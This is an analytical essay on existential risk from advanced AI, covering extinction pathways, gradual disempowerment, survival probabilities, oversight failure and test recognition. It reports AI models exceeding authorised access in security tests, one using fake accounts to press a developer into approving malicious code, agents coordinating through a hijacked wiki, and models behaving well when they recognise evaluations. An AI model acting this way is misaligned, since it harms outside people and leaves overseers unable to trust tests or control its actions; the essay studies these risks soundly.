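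These results support Amodei against anyone who claims to know from theory what goals a future model will have. But a misaligned model with odd motives can be as deadly as one with a calculated plan to gain power. Although Amodei has a commercial interest in concluding that careful companies may keep building AI, his milder claim does not flatter his industry. It is also easier to defend than the claim that doom is inevitable or the claim that models will simply do as their makers ask.

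### What would still have to go wrong

A model that blackmails someone, or even one that kills a million people, has not ended humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, lay out a chain that runs from an initial hazard to a permanent outcome, and argue that each arrow in it needs its own evidence. Tests showing that a model can deceive people, for instance, say nothing about whether a disease would reach remote islands. Their chain has much in common with the three defence layers, but it begins earlier, with the AI system itself. Applied to a designed disease, it looks like this:

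| Step in the chain | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI system sets out to make a deadly germ, or helps a person who wants one |
| Real-world effects | Somebody makes the germ and releases it |
| Large-scale spread | The disease reaches most of the world |
| Failed intervention | Quarantine, protective equipment and medicine do not contain it |
| Civilisation-scale catastrophe | So many people die that food, power and government break down |
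| Failed recovery | Isolated groups die too, or the survivors never rebuild |
| Permanent outcome | Humanity is extinct, or its collapse is unrecoverable |

Some of these steps could happen together, and blocking one route may leave others open. Permanent disempowerment involves different steps. People hand important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose every realistic way of regaining it. Handing over decisions does not by itself make the loss permanent, because people may still be able to replace the system or take the decisions back.

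In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, leaving aside whether one would try. Their lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate.

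They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads at the places that would burn best, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Their finding agrees with the famine studies.

Vermeer's team at RAND found disease harder to dismiss. They judged that someone could probably design a combination of germs that killed nearly everyone infected, but Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off, and keep running after the people who maintain power stations and data centres had died. The researchers could not say whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they would not rule it out,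 according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

Vermeer's team did not think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. Keeping an effort of that size secret would be very difficult. The world now emits roughly 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most potent of these gases, and 300 million tonnes would be more than 30,000 times as much.

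In every scenario, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it, and survive without humans. The researchers concluded that none of their three scenarios could plausibly kill everyone unless somebody intended it.

That conclusion is reassuring about accidents today, but it depends on people still running the economy. Machines that ran most industry and did not need breathable air or a mild climate might ruin both as a side effect. Carlsmith lists indifference to the conditions people need as one way AI could harm them. RAND also studied only three known methods, and a system more inventive than people might find others. The researchers note that an attacker could also combine methods, for example by firing nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic.

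The study also left out permanent disempowerment, which would not require an AI system to kill anyone.

### When AI does what people ask

People could use an AI that follows instructions perfectly to cause a catastrophe. Amodei points out that the people most able to make a plague rarely want to. Making one currently takes years of training, and people with that training usually have careers and a lot to lose. If an AI model could guide anyone through each step, far more people would be able to make one, including violent people with no scientific skill.

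How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon depends partly on tacit knowledge, practical skill usually learned by doing. If making a germ requires a lot of it, written guidance will not be enough. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments have relied too heavily on this obstacle. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Making a contagious germ may require different skills, so his case weakens the assumption that tacit knowledge is a major barrier but does not refute it. Even a successful attack would be much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than extinction.

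War is another route. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* considers how AI might start or worsen a war between great powers. Governments might fight to avoid losing an AI race they see as all or nothing. AI might help them invent weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. Automated systems might also misjudge an opponent's actions and escalate a crisis nobody wanted.

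A few people could also use AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because commanders of elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Machines that obeyed every order would remove that check. AI could also monitor a whole population and help the authorities stop protests before they grew.

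Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe only if it controlled the world and lasted. Dictatorships usually end because insiders turn on the ruler, a foreign rival defeats the regime, or the ruler dies and the successors quarrel. Automated forces would reduce the threat from insiders. A large enough lead in AI might remove foreign rivals, which is why Amodei worries about a single state or company gaining dominant power over the world. Succession could remain a weakness, unless the machines kept enforcing a dead ruler's orders.

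A tyranny can develop without anyone planning it from the beginning. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes "mission creep", in which governments adopt surveillance they need against people with dangerous AI, then extend it to other purposes. Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world carries a similar danger.

### When institutions stop needing people

People might lose control even if no AI system disobeyed and nobody tried to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. They do so partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot work without people. AI might end that dependence.

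In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People earn money because firms need their work, and firms make what people want because people have money. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both links weaken. A firm that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that does not, so its owners could feel forced to automate even if they dislike the result. Early wage growth might be misleading, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

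Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and everyday cooperation. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, so they tend to have less reason to respond to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated police would need its people even less. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted laws too complicated for anyone to understand.

In the past, a belief that badly damaged the people who held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and spread beliefs among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers.

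Government efforts to repair the damage to the economy can weaken citizens' influence over the state. Suppose a state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but it also makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system obey its owner is not enough, because people in general could lose their influence even if every system did as it was told.

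Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. In a relative loss, people live well but control a shrinking share of what happens. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are producing remarkable new art but have little influence over the states that govern them. In an absolute loss, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford what they need to live.

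Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could plausibly follow, but this is the least certain part of their argument, and it requires much more than permanent disempowerment does. A very small share of a much richer economy could feed everyone, so people would starve only if they lost their property, their legal rights and the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

### Whether people could reverse a gradual loss

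The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe arrives in one abrupt event, such as an AI system seizing control. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms that society could survive separately. Kasirzadeh's main scenario, as Jedlička describes it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), combines manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on computer and biological security, mass surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of people's rights, which together gradually weaken society until it collapses permanently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes a slow loss of resilience that ends when a critical event triggers the catastrophe.

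The distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes is about how they develop, not how bad they are. Accumulative catastrophes can also end in different ways. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse, whereas the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe might keep growing after it had stopped depending on people. Testing individual AI systems may help prevent a decisive catastrophe, but an accumulative one could happen even if every system passed its tests.

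A slow decline also gives people time to fight back. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also resist new technologies, through strikes, laws and political movements. People might resist well before AI had displaced them, because they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers can bring down a healthy bank by believing that it is about to fail. Jedlička is only partly reassured by this, because the expectation of very powerful AI might itself cause severe conflict.

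He is right that a steady slide with no opposition is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they argue that the companies and states that gain from AI will use their growing wealth and influence against it. Competition between countries makes resistance harder still. Suppose one country with 1 per cent of the world's output lets AI run its economy and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the others restrict AI and grow by 3 per cent. After about 30 years, it would produce half of the world's output. The growth rates are invented, but they show why a reversal in most countries might fail unless those countries could also restrain the rest.

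Strikes and soldiers' refusals to follow orders are effective only while employers and armies still need people. If wages rise before they collapse, as in Kulveit and colleagues' model, many people may see no reason to resist until they have lost much of their power to do so.

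## Conditions under which humanity would survive advanced AI

People who expect humanity to survive the arrival of very powerful AI should be able to give a survival story, a specific account of how that would happen. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) bases its accounts on an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. Scientific barriers or a ban on research might keep AI from becoming that powerful. If powerful systems do arrive, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

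Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if it lasts a few thousand years without extinction, near-extinction or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. This would include a world where AI systems ran the governments but left people free in their private lives. If that arrangement never ended, humanity would be permanently disempowered, which is an existential catastrophe but not destruction as they define it. The chance of an existential catastrophe is therefore higher than their figures for destruction.

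### A technical plateau

Humanity could survive because the science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds an AI system that could destroy humanity, either by itself or in the hands of terrorists. Some sceptics argue that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, so "more intelligent than people" may not describe any possible machine. Others think that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on.

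Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. Millions of systems about as capable as people could threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. AI can also help improve AI, and each improvement may speed up the next. The obstacles that sceptics describe might delay progress for decades, but a plateau would have to last thousands of years to ensure humanity's survival.

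The case for a plateau in AI capabilities looks much weaker in late 2026 than it once did. In November, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The best remaining evidence for a plateau comes from open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This weakness in current systems is evidence of a lasting plateau only if better systems turn out to share it.

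### A ban

People could also agree not to build extremely powerful AI, which Cappelen and colleagues call a "cultural plateau". A ban might allow today's systems and forbid stronger ones, but the line between them would be unclear. Banning all machine learning, or even programming languages, would draw a clearer line, but people would have to give up far more. Enforcement would probably focus on the specialised chips used to train large models, because they are scarce and very difficult to make.

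The main difficulty is that AI development is a race. A company or country that builds a powerful system gets much of the benefit, while everyone shares the danger, and if one stops alone, its rivals can carry on. People also disagree about whether the danger is real. Cappelen and colleagues quote Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2024 that there was no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

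The world might still reach agreement in one of three ways. Argument might persuade people, as it eventually did about slavery. AI systems might persuade people not to build their successors, or accidents might frighten governments into acting.

Opinion has moved toward slowing AI development since 2024. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that after a series of incidents OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders wanted AI development to slow down soon. But a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again, and the ban in this story would have to bind every country for thousands of years.

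### Alignment

To survive through alignment, humanity needs only AI systems that have no reason to destroy it. These systems would not have to share the best human values. One might care only about abstract mathematics, for example, or leave to explore space.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such indifference would last. Because of instrumental convergence, a system with no interest in people might still compete with them for resources and resist their control. Indifferent systems would also be useless to their makers. If a company built one that flew off into space, its engineers would try to build another that stayed and made money.

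They also argue, less convincingly, that AI workers will come into serious conflict with people because they will serve competing companies. Human employees also serve competing companies, yet laws and shared interests usually keep the rivalry peaceful. Customers want systems that do as they are told, so the market rewards some kinds of alignment, but it also rewards systems that only appear aligned.

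Current training does not reliably produce even obedience. In a test it reported in August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and told it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic adds to its released models, so ordinary users would probably see such behaviour less often.

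### Oversight

In the last story, some powerful systems do have dangerous aims, but people always catch them in time. Researchers are trying to build lie detectors that compare a model's output with what it represents internally as true, and shutdown switches that a model cannot disable.

Every safeguard of this kind depends on something that can fail, such as an inattentive operator or a faulty switch, and small risks add up over time. If oversight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing fatally each year, the chance of a fatal failure is 63 per cent within 1,000 years and 95 per cent within 3,000. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent over 3,000 years, the yearly risk would have to average less than about 1 in 58,000.

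The yearly risk could fall, however, because AI can help people improve the safeguards. If it kept falling fast enough, the total risk over all future years would stay low, as in the earlier example about Bostrom's urn. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safeguards will not improve in step with the danger. A new ability may appear before anyone knows how to control it, and enough of these intervals would eventually be fatal. They also expect developers to respond to any gain in safety by building something more powerful. These arguments give good reason to doubt that oversight could protect humanity for thousands of years, but weaker reason to doubt that it could work for a few decades while people look for something better.

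Oversight is not yet dependable even for today's models. Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in how leading companies monitor their own systems. Cotra, who investigates AI incidents at METR, writes that nobody has a settled method for assessing whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

### Multiplying the four chances

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection, all of which must fail for AI to destroy humanity. Let *t* be the chance of a technical plateau, and *b* the chance of a ban if there is no technical plateau. Let *a* be the chance that alignment works if there is no plateau or ban, and *o* the chance that oversight works if everything else has failed. Then

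P(destruction) = (1 − t)(1 − b)(1 − a)(1 − o).

They work out the result for several imaginary people:

| Who is estimating | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Someone who favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Someone who favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
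| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The published article also considers a hesitant pessimist, who gives each survival story a chance of between 5 and 25 per cent. It puts this person's chance of destruction between 24 and 81 per cent, but the lower figure should be 32, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316. The article also says that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99 and 34.4 per cent, which differ by a factor of about three.

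Neither error affects the conclusion that the risk is hard to get below 5 per cent. Suppose someone gives the first two stories, a plateau or a ban, a combined chance of 80 per cent. That leaves a 20 per cent chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive, so to keep the total risk under 5 per cent they must be at least 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight will then work. If the rapid progress of 2026 lowers the combined chance of a plateau or ban to 40 per cent, the confidence required rises to about 92 per cent.

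As with the defence layers, multiplying the chances is correct only if each one takes the earlier failures into account. If alignment and oversight each have a 50 per cent chance of working and are independent, both fail 25 per cent of the time. But both might fail for the same reason, for example because the systems are very good at deceiving people. If they always fail together, both fail 50 per cent of the time, and the moderate optimist's estimate doubles from 6.25 to 12.5 per cent. If a ban fails because countries are racing each other, the race will probably also leave less time for work on alignment and oversight.

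The list of stories also has to be complete. Cappelen and colleagues mention other ways to survive, such as escaping to another planet or living among hostile AI systems that keep each other in check. Adding a fifth story with a 50 per cent chance would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3 per cent. Adding enough plausible stories could make almost any danger look small, and Carlsmith's critics make a similar complaint about his six premises.

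Omissions can also make the risk look too low. An obedient AI system offers no protection if its owner wants to kill everyone. People could also lose control of their future gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if no system aims to take it from them. Someone who gives a high figure for alignment after considering only whether AI systems would rebel has left out both dangers.

### One chance or many

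The right figures for alignment and oversight depend largely on whether people can learn to make AI safe by trial and error. Engineers made aircraft and boilers safe that way, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could correct a superintelligence after its first failure.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares building superintelligence to launching a space probe. NASA's $813 million Mars Observer had been flying for 11 months when NASA lost contact with it, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Small amounts of fuel and oxidiser had probably leaked through a valve into the pipes during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had decades of experience with spacecraft, but they could not test this one under the exact conditions of its journey, or repair it after launch. NASA was able to put copies of several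 of the lost instruments on another probe, which reached Mars in 1997, whereas a failed superintelligence might leave nobody to try again.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before then. In a passage quoted beneath the *Irretrievability* essay, Christiano rejects the second claim and expects "a lot of feedback about what works". Weaker systems also cheat, deceive and misunderstand instructions, and developers can study those faults while they can still correct them.

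In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith defines the critical try by the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. A single system might have this power, or many systems might have it only if they acted together. On this definition, people can delay the critical try and gain more time to experiment by keeping powerful systems from controlling weapons, factories and each other.

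A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out that a gradual approach does not remove the difficulty, because at some point people must still use lessons from systems that could not take over to predict the behaviour of one that could. Similarly, a junior clerk who has never stolen from the till may be honest, or may never have seen a chance worth the risk. The clerk's record is some evidence of honesty, but weaker evidence than if the clerk had already had the keys to the vault.

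The length of the experimental period also matters. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, guesses that three years of working with nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. This is only one person's guess, but it gives an idea of how much people on each side think such a period would help.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that no evidence could count against a case like Yudkowsky and Soares's. Yudkowsky and Soares could take bad behavior by a weak system as confirmation, and explain good behavior by saying the system may be waiting for a chance to do harm. This objection is fair against anyone who treats every result as bad news, but some results would be good news even on their theory. If researchers could read models' aims directly, and found that those aims stayed the same as models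 became more capable and had more opportunities to do harm, the gap between weak and strong systems would matter much less.

Trial and error should work well for faults that weak systems already have and cannot hide. It is much less reliable for faults that appear only when a system has real power, or that a system has learned to hide.

### When models recognise a test

Trial and error fails if models behave well only in trials. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has dangerous aims. A dangerous model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. A safe model always behaves well. After the model has passed 100 independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous depends on how good it is at recognising them:

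| Share of tests a dangerous model recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 99% | 61% | 6.3% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that tests can still be very useful when models recognise most of them, and nearly worthless when models recognise almost all of them. In the second case, running more of the same tests helps little.

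Nobody knows where today's models fall on this scale. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that models' ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than the other models they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether newer models did better because training had improved them or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Cotra raises a similar doubt about published alignment scores, because training may have taught models to do well on the tests without changing how they behave elsewhere.

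Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its own models up to July 2026, argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, but lists several ways this could be wrong. Models might have hidden abilities, recognise tests more often than the company believes, or change suddenly as they grow. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

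METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

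Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not ask for any cuts. METR (2025) had already used similar reasoning when it judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

Limited capability is a good reason to be calm about a particular model, but it stops applying as models improve. It also means that people are currently protected mostly by AI's limited power rather than by alignment or oversight. METR may therefore need different grounds for its view of the next models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

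### Accidents as warnings

If people can't learn everything they need from tests, they may learn some of it from accidents. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could lead to a ban after arguments for one had failed. The accident would make the danger hard to deny, and rival governments could agree to forbid whatever had caused it.

A small AI accident is likely to happen but unlikely to change anyone's mind, while one that killed half of humanity would surely lead to a ban but is much less likely. For an accident to lead to a ban, people would also have to see that AI caused it and that a small repair would not prevent the next one.

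Accidents have set back some technologies but not others. The *Hindenburg* disaster of 1937 helped end passenger airship travel. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 injured nobody, yet Cappelen and colleagues note that no American nuclear plant has been built from scratch since. Even so, two new reactors have started up at an existing plant in Georgia, and China has built dozens. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them. A ban on AI would need to last thousands of years, and none of these reactions has lasted nearly that long.

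Cappelen and colleagues conclude that preventing small AI accidents can have a hidden downside, because it may remove the reason to stop AI development. In their example, a safety device stops an AI system in 2030 just before it destroys a small city. Because the city survives, nobody stops AI development, and by 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Had the device failed in 2030, the loss of the city might have led to a ban.

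They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing an accident saves the people it would have harmed, and usually makes little difference to the chance of a ban. They add that people who take accident leveraging seriously may prefer laws that make companies pay for damage over licences that prevent it. That preference is risky because an accident could kill everyone, leaving nobody to pay or receive compensation.

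The story also depends on nobody reacting to the near miss. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended without a nuclear explosion, but within a year the superpowers had set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. A developer who promptly discloses a near miss can give the world much of the warning that an accident would, without the deaths. This answers most of the worry that preventing accidents also prevents warnings, if people believe the disclosure and act on it.

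The incidents of 2026 were an early test of this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four, a January case that came to light only in August. At OpenAI, agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), the company seems to have known about this months before the public did.

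In response to these incidents, the two companies slowed some of their training, and a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, where METR's president testified (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). But people could explain the incidents as ordinary mistakes, much as Cappelen and colleagues predicted. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the hacking was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later retreated from. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests.

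Commentators still disagree about what the incidents mean. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien describe agents that broke loose, gathered resources and hacked other companies. Moody objects that calling the agents "rogue" treats software as a person and hides other important issues. Both views can be partly right. The testers' mistakes gave the models the opportunity, but a well-aligned model would have stopped when it found it was affecting real people.

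### Slow institutions and neglected resilience

Kapoor and colleagues focus as much on the society that adopts AI as on the technology itself. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found better ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

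If Kapoor and colleagues are right, society will have time to notice problems and adjust. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society's safety to depend on every model behaving well. Resilience would add a fifth layer to the survival stories, in which some AI systems do serious harm but society withstands it and recovers.

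The strongest reply is that the most dangerous system could act before institutions adopt it. A hospital may take ten years to change its procedures, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends. Cotra warns that nobody can rule out AI suddenly improving itself until it could topple states or overpower humanity. Slow institutions would then be a disadvantage, because they would also be slow to defend themselves. The incidents of 2026 support part of this reply, since the models reached outside systems during testing, before customers were involved.

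Even a very capable AI system that could break into computers would need electricity, chips and machinery to control the world, and for now people operate most of these. Vermeer's team at RAND similarly concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. How much this protects humanity depends on how long people stay in charge of essential services.

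People may not be able to switch off AI systems for much longer. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is quickly becoming essential to American infrastructure, and that organisations are adopting it faster than they can protect themselves against the risks. Institutions evidently adopt a technology quickly when it saves them money. If power companies and water suppliers keep enough trained staff and manual controls to operate without AI, people will still be able to switch off a system that has gone wrong.

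## Whether the danger passes, and whether going faster helps

Many people who worry about existential risk believe we live in a time of perils, when risk is high but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. The phrase comes from Sagan, who imagined that science gives the inhabitants of many worlds the power to destroy themselves. Some limit what they do with it and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Parfit similarly wrote that we live during the "hinge of history", and expected humanity to survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. Ord describes the present in much the same way in *The precipice*.

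If the danger is temporary, a few generations could secure a very long future by getting through it, but if the risk stays high, each escape only delays disaster. The answer also affects how fast people should develop new technology, because hurrying might bring the safe period closer or cause the disaster that prevents it.

### Reasons to expect a safer future

Sagan thought that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring" to stay alive. One disaster could kill everyone on a single planet, but self-governing settlements on many planets would be unlikely to all fail at once.

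Ord puts more weight on wisdom. He compares humanity to a young person who may grow more patient, prudent and united, and argues that humanity as a whole could develop these virtues even if the average person did not. For example, governments might formally represent future generations, and rival states might learn to cooperate.

New technology can also protect people, and richer societies can afford to spend more on safety. Some economists think pollution rises as a poor country industrialises, then falls once people are rich enough to value clean air more than extra income. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve, and existential risk might follow a similar one.

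### What a safer century is worth

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a higher existential risk is more valuable to reduce only if the risk will soon fall.

Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and let *E* be the number of centuries that humanity can expect to get through. With a chance of 1 − r, humanity gets through this century and then faces the same prospects again. So

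E = (1 − r)(1 + E), which gives E = (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent, *E* is 0.8/0.2, or four centuries. If a great effort halves the risk to 10 per cent, but only in this century, the expected future becomes 0.9 × (1 + 4), or 4.5 centuries, a gain of half a century. At a risk of 2 per cent, the expected future is 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises it to 49.5, which is the same gain. Halving a smaller risk prevents fewer disasters, but each disaster prevented saves a longer future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

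Pessimism about risk weakens the case for reducing it even more if the effort removes a fixed amount of risk. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk gains a twentieth of a century on average if the risk is 20 per cent every century, and half a century if it is 2 per cent. The gain is smaller when risk is high because people who escape one catastrophe remain exposed to all the later ones. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists ignoring this background risk among the errors that lead people to overvalue their efforts.

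He also checks whether two more generous assumptions would help. The first is that life keeps improving and populations keep growing, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one, and the hundredth ten thousand times as much. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 present-day centuries if the risk is 20 per cent, but 49,950 if it is 0.2 per cent. The second is that the same effort cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century, with no growth in value. This gains only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20 per cent.

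Reducing this century's risk adds far more to our expected future if we are in a time of perils, a period of high risk that eventually ends. Suppose the 20 per cent risk per century lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent. A civilisation that survives those two centuries can expect another 9,999. Its chance of surviving them is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Halving this century's risk raises that chance to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. The extra eight percentage points add about 800 centuries to its expected future, compared with half a century if the risk never falls.

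That result depends on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk falls. This table gives the number of centuries gained by halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent:

| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 5 | 4 | 41 | 410 |
| 10 | 2 | 14 | 135 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 2 | 15 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

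The figures in the bottom row are so low because a civilisation facing a 20 per cent risk for 50 centuries has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching safety. The right-hand column requires a risk of 0.01 per cent a century, which is slightly below the tightest ceiling that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put on natural risk, so human-made dangers would have to disappear almost entirely.

### Whether the risk could fall that far

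Thorstad doubts that anything will cut the risk by a factor of two thousand within a few centuries. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame new technology. Future technology will be even more powerful, so by their reasoning the risk should rise unless something else changes.

Space settlement would mainly protect against natural disasters, which make up a tiny part of the risk that worries people like Ord. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over the Earth and then be stopped by "a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that terrorists could kill everyone on Earth but fail to get their germ to another planet. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning, but building them would take millennia. Thorstad's argument seems right for an enemy that pursues people, but less so for accidents.

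Thorstad complains that neither Sagan nor Ord explains how humanity will become wise, or how wisdom would lower the risk so quickly. One possible explanation is that humanity would unite. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people joined a world government, that government would have twenty times as many people to protect. Thorstad infers that unity could make existential risk matter at most twenty times as much to a government, which is far less than the pessimist needs. But this counts only how much governments care. Two rivals that stop an arms race can remove a danger that neither could remove alone, however much it cared.

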